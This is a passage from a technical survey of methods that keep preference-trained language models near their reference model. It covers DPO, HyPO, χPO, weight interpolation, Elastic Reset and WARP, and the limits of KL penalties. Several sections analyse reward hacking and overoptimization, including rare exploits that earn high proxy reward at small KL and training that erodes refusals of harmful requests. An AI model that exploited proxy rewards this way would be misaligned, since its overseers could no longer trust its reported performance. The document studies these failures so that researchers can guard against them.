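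$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which can't be positive. Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of such responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as this happened. What matters is where the lost probability goes.

Razin and colleagues studied that question in a simple setting where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to agree or disagree with a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

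| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens with another meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None notable |

The drop in the last row is the largest, but it is harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". In the other rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made an opposite answer more likely.

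This can happen because a network computes token scores from shared internal features rather than storing a separate score for each token. As a simplification, suppose the only feature is how negative a token is, with values of 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". To favor "No" over "Never", the update makes the model's internal state less negative. A one-unit shift lowers the score of "Never" by 2, lowers "No" by 1 and raises "Yes" by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most.

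The same mechanism can also help. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the best response is missing from the data, shared features can let DPO make it more likely while both recorded responses become less likely. The loss doesn't determine whether the mechanism helps or harms.

Razin and colleagues also tried to use DPO to make two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labeled refusals, which counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

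For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models were mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. To identify harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. Across five subsets of a general preference dataset, the ranking by this measure exactly matched the ranking by how far the preferred responses' log-probabilities fell. A simple comparison of the responses' wording did not predict the fall. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the least similar responses raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.

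### What the data would have to cover

Song and colleagues asked when training on a fixed dataset can keep the policy near the reference model. Their answer is a condition called *global coverage*. It requires a constant $C$ such that, for every policy that training could return and every response,

$$\pi(y\mid x)\le C\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Under global coverage, the KL can't exceed $\ln C$, because it is an average log-ratio. DPO also provably gets close to the best penalized reward if it learns the rewards accurately on the reference model's samples. Without global coverage, DPO has no such guarantee. A policy can fit the rewards almost perfectly on those samples and still have an infinite KL if it puts some probability on a response that the reference model never produces.

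Language models give every response a nonzero probability, so the KL stays finite, but the constant is too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at least one 500-token response has a reference probability of $10^{-2500}$ or less. If a policy could learn to write that response every time, the bound on the KL would be at least 5,756 nats. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also states that a version of DPO derived from the forward KL needs an even stronger condition.

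RLHF can manage with less. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the formula for the tilted reference gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[r]}{\beta}-\log Z\le\frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

The data then need to cover only policies within that distance. For scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.05, the limit is 200 nats. This limit is loose and applies to the optimum rather than to every training run, but it holds for any dataset and depends directly on β. DPO has no such limit because its reward is the log-ratio, which has no bound outside the data.

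DPO and RLHF share an optimum if DPO's implied rewards are correct for every possible response. Training on a finite dataset can at best make those rewards accurate for responses like the ones in that dataset, so the common claim that the two methods are equivalent needs qualification.

### Measured distances and fresh samples

Song and colleagues also measured the KL after DPO, using Pythia models that summarized Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, with β = 0.05. They compared DPO with a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss but adds a reverse-KL penalty. To compute the penalty, HyPO samples new responses from the current policy during training, and these need no preference labels or reward scores. It treats the log-ratio of the whole response as a fixed penalty on that response, which gives the correct gradient.

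| Model | Method | KL (nats) | Reward model score | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 0.16 | 42.2% |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 0.37 | 46.4% |
| 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 2.43 | 44.4% |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 2.51 | 50.5% |

The DPO policies moved at least 0.85 and 1.3 nats per token from their reference models, which is very far for a summary. For the larger model, the reward scores of DPO and HyPO differ by no more than the variation between random seeds, so they are nearly equal, but HyPO's KL was 20 nats lower. When training ran for five epochs, HyPO also limited the further growth in KL better than DPO did.

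The 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer that Stiennon and colleagues trained with PPO reached only about 19 nats at the same β. The comparison is rough because the starting models and reward models differ and PPO may have stopped well short of its optimum. In Shenfeld and colleagues' 2025 chemistry experiment, on-policy methods also moved less than SimPO, a relative of DPO, for the same accuracy. However, that experiment used verifiable rewards and did not include DPO itself.

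These results do not necessarily contradict the original DPO paper's movie review experiment, where DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL. That comparison does not show how far a run at a given β will move from the reference model. DPO could get more reward for its KL on an easy task and still move much too far on a harder one.

HyPO loses some of DPO's speed because it samples during training. In Song and colleagues' summarization runs, DPO took one to two hours and HyPO took four to five. Training a chat model took 3 hours with DPO and 18 with HyPO. HyPO's win rate was still lower than published PPO results. In the chat experiment, the starting model scored 8.10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO, so HyPO mainly avoided the drop that DPO caused. The HyPO chat run also used a length penalty, which may account for some of the difference.

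Another approach is to collect new preference labels on fresh samples and continue DPO with those pairs. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which this online version of DPO reaches a better policy than either offline DPO or RLHF. The example has a single adjustable parameter, so it shows that fresh comparisons can help, but not how often they do. Sampling from the model is not enough by itself. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs all came from the model they were about to train, but the two responses in a pair were often too similar to be useful.

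### Changes to the loss

The simplest change is to add a supervised term that rewards a high probability for the preferred response. In the worked example, adding $-\log\pi(y^+)$ with a weight of 1 gives the reference model a total loss of 3.00. The policies that lower the preferred response's probability to 0.05 have a loss of 3.43, while the policy that raises it to 0.20 has a loss of 2.04. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but removing pairs with similar responses raised refusal rates more.

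In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) analyze a version of this remedy that averages the supervised term over the reference model's samples, which amounts to a forward-KL penalty. They prove that it can still fail to prevent overoptimization unless the set of possible policies is convex, which is not the case for language models.

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL divergence is too weak a measure. If a policy gives 1% probability to a response that is $e^{100}$ times rarer under the reference model, the response adds only 1 nat to the KL. Yet a reward learned from the reference model's samples is unreliable for such a response. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so the same response would add about $10^{41}$.

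Their method, χPO, uses both divergences. It replaces each log-ratio in the DPO loss with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under an ordinary KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times more probable than it is under the reference model. For χPO, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor. In the worked example, the DPO loss is the same whether the preferred response gains probability or both responses lose it, while the χPO loss is 0.36 in the first case and 0.41 in the second.

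The main result guarantees that χPO does nearly as well as any policy the data cover adequately, whereas DPO needs data that cover every policy it might return. But the last two policies in the example still have the same χPO loss, because that loss, like DPO's, depends only on the recorded pair. The guarantee also assumes that the implied rewards stay within a fixed range for all responses, including those outside the data. The best β depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know.

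SimPO removes the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy. One motive, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), is that DPO's implied reward is poorly calibrated for responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compares the original responses in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with responses from many different models, with new responses from one model. For the new responses, the fixed number that the reference model contributes to each pair was closer to zero on average and varied less, so the reference model had less influence on the loss and dropping it changed less. This supports removing the reference model when the pairs come from the policy's own starting model, but it is also a reason to doubt that the reference model was restraining the policy much.

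## Resetting and averaging weights toward the initial model

The penalties and losses described so far keep a policy near its reference model by comparing the probabilities the two give to text. Another approach is to move the trained weights part of the way back to their initial values. This step needs no prompts, sampling or reward model.

### Interpolating between two models

Write $\theta_{\mathrm{init}}$ for the weights before reinforcement learning and $\theta_{\mathrm{trained}}$ for the weights after it. The interpolated model has the weights

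$$\theta_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\mathrm{init}}+\eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{trained}}.$$

Linear interpolation between the initial and trained weights gives the initial model at η = 0 and the trained policy at η = 1. At η = 0.3, every weight keeps 30% of the change that training made.

Averaging the weights of two working models can produce a model that doesn't work. For example, a network can compute $|x|$ with two hidden units, as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. A second network computes the same function with the units in the opposite order, so the units' input weights are 1 and −1 in the first network and −1 and 1 in the second. Averaging them gives two zeros, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every $x$.

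Models fine-tuned from the same start mostly avoid this problem, presumably because their units keep the same roles. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) relies on linear mode connectivity, the observation that when two models come from one pretrained model, the models on the straight line between their weights usually perform well too. This is an empirical pattern, and it depends on the weights changing fairly little during fine-tuning. *Agentic-VLA* (2026), which averages robot policies to get a starting point for a new task, gives the same two conditions, a shared pretrained model and limited changes afterwards. The training that follows can also correct flaws in its averaged policy.

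When the weights change only slightly, a network's logits are roughly linear in its weights, so interpolating weights has nearly the same effect as mixing the two models' logits, which approximates training at a different β. By that rule, η = 0.5 corresponds to doubling β. The correspondence gets worse as the changes grow. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the logit mixture, suggest combining weights instead to reduce the computation needed to generate text, since only one model has to run.

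### Distance in weights and KL

A policy can be close to the initial model in weights and far from it in KL, or the reverse. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the standard approximation for a small change $\delta$ in the weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to each combination of weight changes. Suppose a model has only two weights, and $F$ has 400 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing the first weight by 0.1 raises the KL from the original model to 2 nats, while changing only the second by 0.1 raises it to 0.0002 nats. The KL differs by a factor of 10,000 even though both changes move the weights the same distance.

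Some large weight changes have no effect on the output. In the network for $|x|$, multiplying a unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. It is therefore unsurprising that weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than KL did in Shenfeld and colleagues' small classifier.

If the trained model differs only slightly from the initial model, the gain in reward along the line between their weights is proportional to the square root of the KL. An interpolated model that keeps a fraction η of the gain therefore has only η² of the KL.

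| η | Share of reward gain kept | Share of KL kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% |

Ramé and colleagues observed this pattern when they lowered η, which reduced KL proportionally more than reward. But any small move away from a reference model follows the same relation, so a curve of this shape is weak evidence that interpolation helps. It is more useful to compare interpolated policies with policies that reached the same KL by training.

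### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, return the policy toward its start during training. The method keeps a running average of the policy's weights and adds two resets to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. The policy and the running average both start at the initial weights.
2. After each update, the average moves slightly toward the policy. With a decay of 0.995, it keeps 99.5% of its old value and takes 0.5% from the policy.
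3. At fixed intervals, the policy takes on the weights of the average, and the average goes back to the initial weights.

The network that estimates expected reward is not reset, which helps the policy recover its lost reward quickly.

How far a reset moves the policy back toward the initial model depends on the initial model's share of the average. After the average has been updated $m$ times, that share is $0.995^m$. In one experiment, Noukhovitch and colleagues reset a small GPT-2 every 17 epochs, or about 21,800 policy updates. If the average moves after every policy update, as they describe, almost nothing of the initial model is left by then, and resetting the average should make no difference to the next reset. Yet they found in an ablation that it helped. If the average moved only once per epoch, the share would be 92%. Anyone reproducing the method should therefore check the code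 for how often the average moves.

**Translation.** The first test used two six-layer translation models, one from French to English and one from English to German. Training rewarded the pair for translating French into German by way of English, but never gave them correct English translations. The intermediate text could therefore drift away from normal English. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations, averaged over five seeds.

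| Method | French to German (the task) | French to English (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| French–English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With the original translation training mixed in | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all of the task gain with no loss of English relative to the frozen model. Unlike the usual KL penalty, however, the one used here measured distance from a separate, small language model trained on English text, so it could keep the English fluent without keeping it faithful to the French. The final scores also come 4,000 steps after the second reset, which is a favorable point for Elastic Reset, although it had the best trade-off over the whole run as well.

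**Movie reviews.** The second test trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to write positive reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Drift was the rise in the model's perplexity on real reviews, where higher perplexity means it predicts human text less well. The initial model had a sentiment score of 0.489 and a perplexity of 32.45. PPO with β = 0.1 raised these to 0.596 and 33.45, and Elastic Reset with β = 0.001 raised them to 0.611 and 33.32. The differences between the two methods are no larger than the standard errors.

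Noukhovitch and colleagues also swept β on this task. For PPO, they tried zero and values from 0.01 to 1. Larger values gave a better trade-off but slowed training. Elastic Reset matched PPO's best trade-off without any penalty and beat it with a small one. This comparison was at equal reward, with drift measured by perplexity rather than KL. They report similar results on the translation task.

The largest test trained LLaMA-7B to answer programming questions from StackExchange, with a reward model learned from users' upvotes. Both methods used β = 0.02, and training changed only a small set of added weights.

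| | Gain in reward | Perplexity on StackExchange | HumanEval, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
| PPO | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

Elastic Reset had about the same KL as PPO or slightly more at low rewards, and much less at high rewards. It also kept the model's HumanEval programming score, while PPO lost 3.2 points, or about five of the benchmark's 164 problems. But PPO was run with only one β, and a different coefficient might have done as well. The rewards came from three reward models trained on the same data with different seeds. Such models can share errors, and Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation could hide overoptimization.

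### WARP

Weight averaged rewarded policies (WARP) averages model weights at three points. Ramé and colleagues tested it on Gemma 7B, a 2024 chat model from Google, using a simple policy gradient algorithm, a learned reward and β = 0.1.

**A moving anchor.** The first stage keeps a KL penalty but measures it from a running average of the policy:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}\leftarrow(1-\mu)\,\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}+\mu\,\theta_{\mathrm{policy}}.$$

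The default μ is 0.01, so if the policy moves by the same amount at every step, the average follows about 100 steps behind it. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves. Doubling the speed doubles the gap and roughly quadruples the KL, but a policy that moves slowly can eventually go any distance from the initial model. The constraint toward the initial model therefore weakens as training proceeds, as it also does when the reference is replaced with the current policy.

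Ramé and colleagues compared the moving anchor with fixed anchors at several values of β. With no penalty, the KL reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps. With a fixed anchor, the reward leveled off at −0.62 for β = 0.1 and at −0.46 for β = 0.01. The fixed anchor with β = 0.01 matched the moving anchor while KL was low, but the moving anchor went on to reach higher rewards. Its advantage at higher KL is harder to interpret, because a fixed anchor with an even smaller β might also have reached those rewards.

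**Merging several policies.** The second stage trains two policies separately, each with its own moving anchor. The only difference between the runs is the order of the prompts. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be their changes from the initial weights, and $\Omega$ the angle between these changes. Spherical interpolation merges them with equal shares as

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}}=\theta_{\mathrm{init}}+\frac{\sin(\Omega/2)}{\sin\Omega}\,(\delta_1+\delta_2).$$

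The changes turned out to be almost at right angles, which makes the fraction about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary average. If both changes have length 1, the spherical merge also has length 1, while the ordinary average has length 0.71 and so lies closer to the initial model. This explains why Ramé and colleagues found that spherical merging gave higher rewards and slightly higher KL. But both merges point in the same direction. WARP merges each layer separately, and as long as the angle is similar in every layer, the ordinary average is the spherical merge with η = 0.71. The choice of merge therefore matters little for two policies with equal shares if one also sweeps η.

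Merging could help because it averages out changes that are specific to one run. Suppose two policies each have a KL of 20 nats, with 10 from a change they share and 10 from a change unrelated to the other policy's. The shared change produces all the reward. In the quadratic approximation, an ordinary average of the two policies keeps the shared change and halves the KL from the rest, so the merged policy gets the same reward at 15 nats. Consistent with this explanation, results improved as Ramé and colleagues merged more policies, up to five.

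The third stage interpolates between the initial model (η = 0) and the merged one (η = 1). The interpolated models had higher rewards than the two training runs did at the same KL. Longer training raised the reward even at low KL, though reaching a low KL then required a smaller η. The model at η = 0.3 became the initial model for another round of all three stages.

Ramé and colleagues also compared the resulting models side by side with two models from Mistral. A positive score means the judge preferred the Gemma policy, and an answer rated "slightly better" counts for 0.5.

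| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Moving anchor only | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, third round | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth round | 0.24 | 0.17 |

By this measure, the improvement came from merging and interpolation, and it stopped after the third round. The three rounds took 46,000 training steps in total, compared with 9,000 for a standard single run. The third-round model scored higher than Gemma 1.1 on all six benchmarks, with the largest difference on GSM8K (66.8% against 55.6%). Since Gemma 1.1 is a separate release, this comparison doesn't measure how much forgetting either method caused.

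WARP beat the fixed penalties at equal KL, but it used more computation, and the comparison relied on the same reward score that WARP was trained to raise. Ramé and colleagues trained with the largest reward model they had, which left no stronger one to serve as a gold reward. They note that their reward model is accurate only at low KL. A test that interpolated a single policy, trained with an ordinary fixed penalty, back toward the initial model would separate the benefit of that step from the benefit of WARP's other two stages.

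Averaging can also change the reference model itself. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini, 2024) uses an averaged model as a fixed reference and reports better results than PPO with Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. The averaged reference let the policy move further in KL, so the two methods were not compared at equal KL. Research from 2026 still uses running averages as anchors. Examples are *EMA Policy Gradient* and *EMAgnet*, which studies programs that learn games by playing against themselves.

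### Different proportions for different layers

WARP uses one η for the whole network, but each group of layers $g$ can have its own:

$$\theta_g=(1-\eta_g)\,\theta_{\mathrm{init},g}+\eta_g\,\theta_{\mathrm{trained},g}.$$

Averaging different layers with the initial model in different proportions is worth doing if some layers hold more of the abilities that preference training damages and others hold more of what it taught. Averaging different layers produces quite different trade-offs between preference scores and lost abilities, and averaging the lower layers can help. Researchers have used separate proportions with OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B to reduce the alignment tax, the drop in benchmark performance that Ouyang and colleagues saw in InstructGPT.

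With three groups and five possible values for each, the search grows from five candidates to 125. None of them needs more training, but each has to be tested unless someone finds a shortcut, and the search can protect only the abilities that the tests cover. A high preference score with few benchmark losses also does not show that the method beats a tuned penalty at equal KL, because the weights and benchmark scores can both stay close to the initial model's while the KL differs.

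### Averaging checkpoints to recover varied reasoning

The methods described so far average weights to preserve abilities. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that averaging can also restore variety lost during supervised fine-tuning. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on worked solutions to maths problems for ten epochs. Accuracy with one attempt (pass@1) kept rising, while the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts (pass@32) peaked early and then fell.

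Both can happen together because pass@k depends on how accuracy is spread over problems. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt has probability $1-(1-p)^k$ of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts. For example, one model might always solve the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@4 is 50% for the first model and 94% for the second. Longer training made Gemma more like the first model, in that it tended to repeat a single line of reasoning for each problem, whether right or wrong.

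Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of each later checkpoint equally with those of the checkpoint after the first epoch. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1 than the later checkpoint alone. Sampling at a higher temperature did not achieve this, because it made answers more varied but less accurate. On 500 competition problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5% to 7% better when a vote or a reward model chose among several answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on general reasoning data also improved on AIME 2024 by both measures.

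These were supervised checkpoints, and the early one had already had an epoch of fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that averaging restores variety lost in reinforcement learning. It is still relevant to the KL penalty, because the penalty at best preserves the initial proportions among equally good answers, as Dang and colleagues also prove for a simplified setting. When they continued training with GRPO, the averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data than either the final checkpoint or an earlier one. Olmo 3 lost most of its variety before reinforcement learning, so that earlier stage would be the natural place to try averaging.

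### Interpolation as a substitute for the penalty

Choosing a trade-off by interpolation takes much less compute than choosing one with the penalty. A sweep over β needs a training run for each value, while a sweep over η needs one trained policy and a few minutes of arithmetic per model, plus testing. Lowering η also moves the policy back toward the initial model on every prompt, whereas the penalty compares the two models only on the training prompts. This difference may be why Elastic Reset kept LLaMA's programming score when PPO with the same β did not.

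Interpolation cannot influence the training run. A policy learns from its own samples, so once it has drifted into gibberish, it no longer trains on good responses. WARP's run without a penalty passed a KL divergence of 200 nats in about 1,000 steps, and interpolating back from there shrinks the useful changes and the exploits together. A KL penalty can change their proportions because it more heavily penalizes exploits that are improbable under the reference model. Elastic Reset partly avoids this limitation by moving the policy back during training, after which it learns from more ordinary text again. Elastic Reset and WARP both gave their best results with a KL penalty still in place.

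A small η also guarantees little about any particular output. Suppose the initial model refuses a harmful request 99.3% of the time (a log-odds of 5), and training moves the log-odds to −15. If logits are linear in the weights, the refusal rate changes as follows.

| η | Log-odds of refusing | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 0.3 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0.7% |

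At η = 0.3, the value WARP uses between rounds, the weights have moved only 30% of the way from the initial model to the trained one, but the model has lost most of its refusals. A KL penalty would not have prevented this, because the KL on that prompt is about 3.1 nats, which lowers the reward by only 0.06 points at β = 0.02. But measuring the KL on such prompts would reveal the change, whereas η is the same whether or not the model still refuses.

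Neither Noukhovitch and colleagues nor Ramé and colleagues tested whether interpolation can replace the KL penalty as a defense against reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty improved gold reward no more than early stopping did. If that holds generally, interpolating an unpenalized policy back to the same KL might work as well as the penalty, provided that training had not already gone too far. Testing this would require a gold reward model to compare penalized, early-stopped and interpolated policies at matched KL.

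## Whether a small KL means humanlike behavior

A pretrained language model imitates text that people wrote, and the KL penalty holds the policy near a model descended from it. One could conclude that a policy with a small KL still behaves much like a human writer. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The reference model behaves like human writers.
2. A policy with a small KL from the reference model behaves like the reference model.
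3. The penalty keeps the KL small on the prompts and tokens that matter.

### Is the reference model humanlike?

Much of the data used to fine-tune a reference model may come from other models, as it did for Olmo 3's Think series. A small KL from such a reference partly means that the trained policy behaves like those other models.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) compared chat models directly with people. Eight of the researchers answered 100 prompts that allow many good answers, such as a request for a riddle. To measure variety, the team trained a classifier to group answers that a user would find interchangeable, then counted the groups. The classifier matched human labels on 79% of test pairs.

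The full benchmark has 1,100 prompts. In ten samples per prompt, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers and Claude 3 Opus gave 2.0. Larger models often repeated themselves more. For example, Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7 different answers and Llama 3.1 405B gave 3.2, though the larger model's answers were more useful overall. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five published samples, while the eight people named eight different cars. They all came from one institution, so a broader group would probably have varied more. The models date from 2024, so these numbers don't describe current ones.

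But this compares one model with a group of people. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a single person would probably recommend the same car every time. A model could therefore resemble one writer without resembling the population whose text it learned from. The models rarely gave varied answers by default, but three of them roughly matched the human group's variety when the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one.

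The benchmark tested finished chat models, so it can't show whether their reference models were already less varied than people. The Olmo 3 results suggest that reference models can be, since most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3 came before reinforcement learning.

Using the pretrained model as the reference would avoid that loss, but pretrained models differ from human writers in other ways. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks. The pretrained Llama 3.1 model seemed the most varied by a measure that ignores quality, but very few of its programs ran without errors. Preference-tuned models produced a larger number of distinct working programs than pretrained or supervised models, although those programs differed less from one another. Human programmers' finished work usually runs,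 so some of the pretrained model's variety comes from imitating people poorly.

### What a small KL permits

Suppose the reference model were perfectly humanlike. Let a policy give probability $\alpha$ to one response that has probability $q$ under the reference model, and keep the reference model's proportions among all other responses. Its KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{q}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}.$$

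With $\alpha$ = 1% and $q=e^{-50}$, the KL is about 0.44 nats. That is less than the 0.64 nats of best-of-4 sampling, and at β = 0.02 the penalty is under 0.01 points of reward. Yet the policy produces this response about once in 100 samples, while the reference model would produce it about once in 5 × 10²¹. If the response is dangerous medical advice, that is an important difference in behavior despite the small KL.

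A harmless change can have a much larger KL. Suppose the policy opens every response with a fixed greeting that the reference model would write with probability $e^{-20}$, and then continues exactly as the reference model would after that greeting. The KL is 20 nats, 45 times the KL of the dangerous change.

As with losses on old tasks, the share of responses with any given property can change by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.44 nats, the share could change by up to 47 percentage points. To limit every such change to one percentage point, the KL would have to be below 0.0002 nats. At 10 nats, which policies trained with RLHF often reach, a behavior that appears in one in a million of the reference model's responses could appear in about three quarters of the policy's responses.

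### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The penalized objective favors such rare responses if they earn enough reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as a response's true utility plus an error. They show that the penalty's effect depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference model has a reward above $t$. The reward is *heavy-tailed* if $e^{at}\bar F(t)$ grows without limit for every positive $a$, so $\bar F(t)$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. For example, a normal distribution is light-tailed, and a distribution whose tail shrinks like $t^{-3}$ is heavy-tailed.

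If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any average reward one cares to name with a KL as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, choose a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses with rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, where $c$ is the desired gain. Keep the reference model's proportions above the threshold, and do the same below it. Each response above the threshold earns more than $t$, so together they add roughly $c$ or more to the average. When the threshold is high, the KL is close to

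$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

As the threshold $t$ rises, the policy can produce these responses less often for the same gain, because each one earns more reward. They also become rarer under the reference model, which makes the logarithm in the KL larger. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL approaches zero. The table shows the KL for a gain of about 10 points or more.

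| Threshold | Policy's probability of exceeding it | KL if the tail is $t^{-3}$ | KL if the tail is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.68 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.00 nats |

If true utility is light-tailed, a KL near zero also keeps average utility near the reference model's. The policy then has an enormous proxy reward, but its responses are no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Raising β doesn't help, because with a heavy-tailed reward the normalizing constant $Z$ is infinite at every β, so the tilted reference doesn't exist.

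The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL would both grow during training. They are more worried about a controller that holds the KL at a target. A policy can then raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and may give up ordinary quality to keep the KL at the target. They argue this part informally and don't prove it.

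Light tails lead to a better result. If utility and error are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the tilted reference grows without limit as β approaches zero. The independence condition matters a great deal here. In their counterexample, utility follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Errors are then light-tailed and average to zero at every level of utility, but nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large errors. (They give zero as the limit of average utility under ever stricter selection. It should be 1, the top of the mediocre range, but either way it stops growing.)

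They favor this kind of dependence as the explanation for the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts from a Llama 2 chat model looked approximately normal. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens also looked approximately normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches extreme values, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly.

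The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched the chat model would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. With the same KL, a policy could always give a response that ranks in the top 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's responses by reward.

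So the results for these two models give little reason to worry about the heavy-tailed case. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. Bounded rewards, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, rule out the theorem's problem. Clipping other rewards can create a different error. For example, if developers clip the profit used to reward a trading agent, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward, so the agent doesn't learn to distinguish them.

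### Chi-squared divergence and correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, examine what one can guarantee if the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $\rho>0$ on the reference model's behavior, which is a weaker and more realistic assumption. They define a policy as hacking the reward if its true reward is below the reference model's.

The correlation alone guarantees nothing about the true reward of a policy with a small KL. Suppose a response has a reference probability of $e^{-50}$ and a true reward of minus one billion. It adds only about 0.0002 to the variance of the true reward under the reference model, so it hardly affects the correlation. But a policy that writes this response 1% of the time has a KL of only 0.44 nats, and the response lowers its average true reward by 10 million.

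The chi-squared divergence, which χPO also uses, does allow a guarantee. Its formula is

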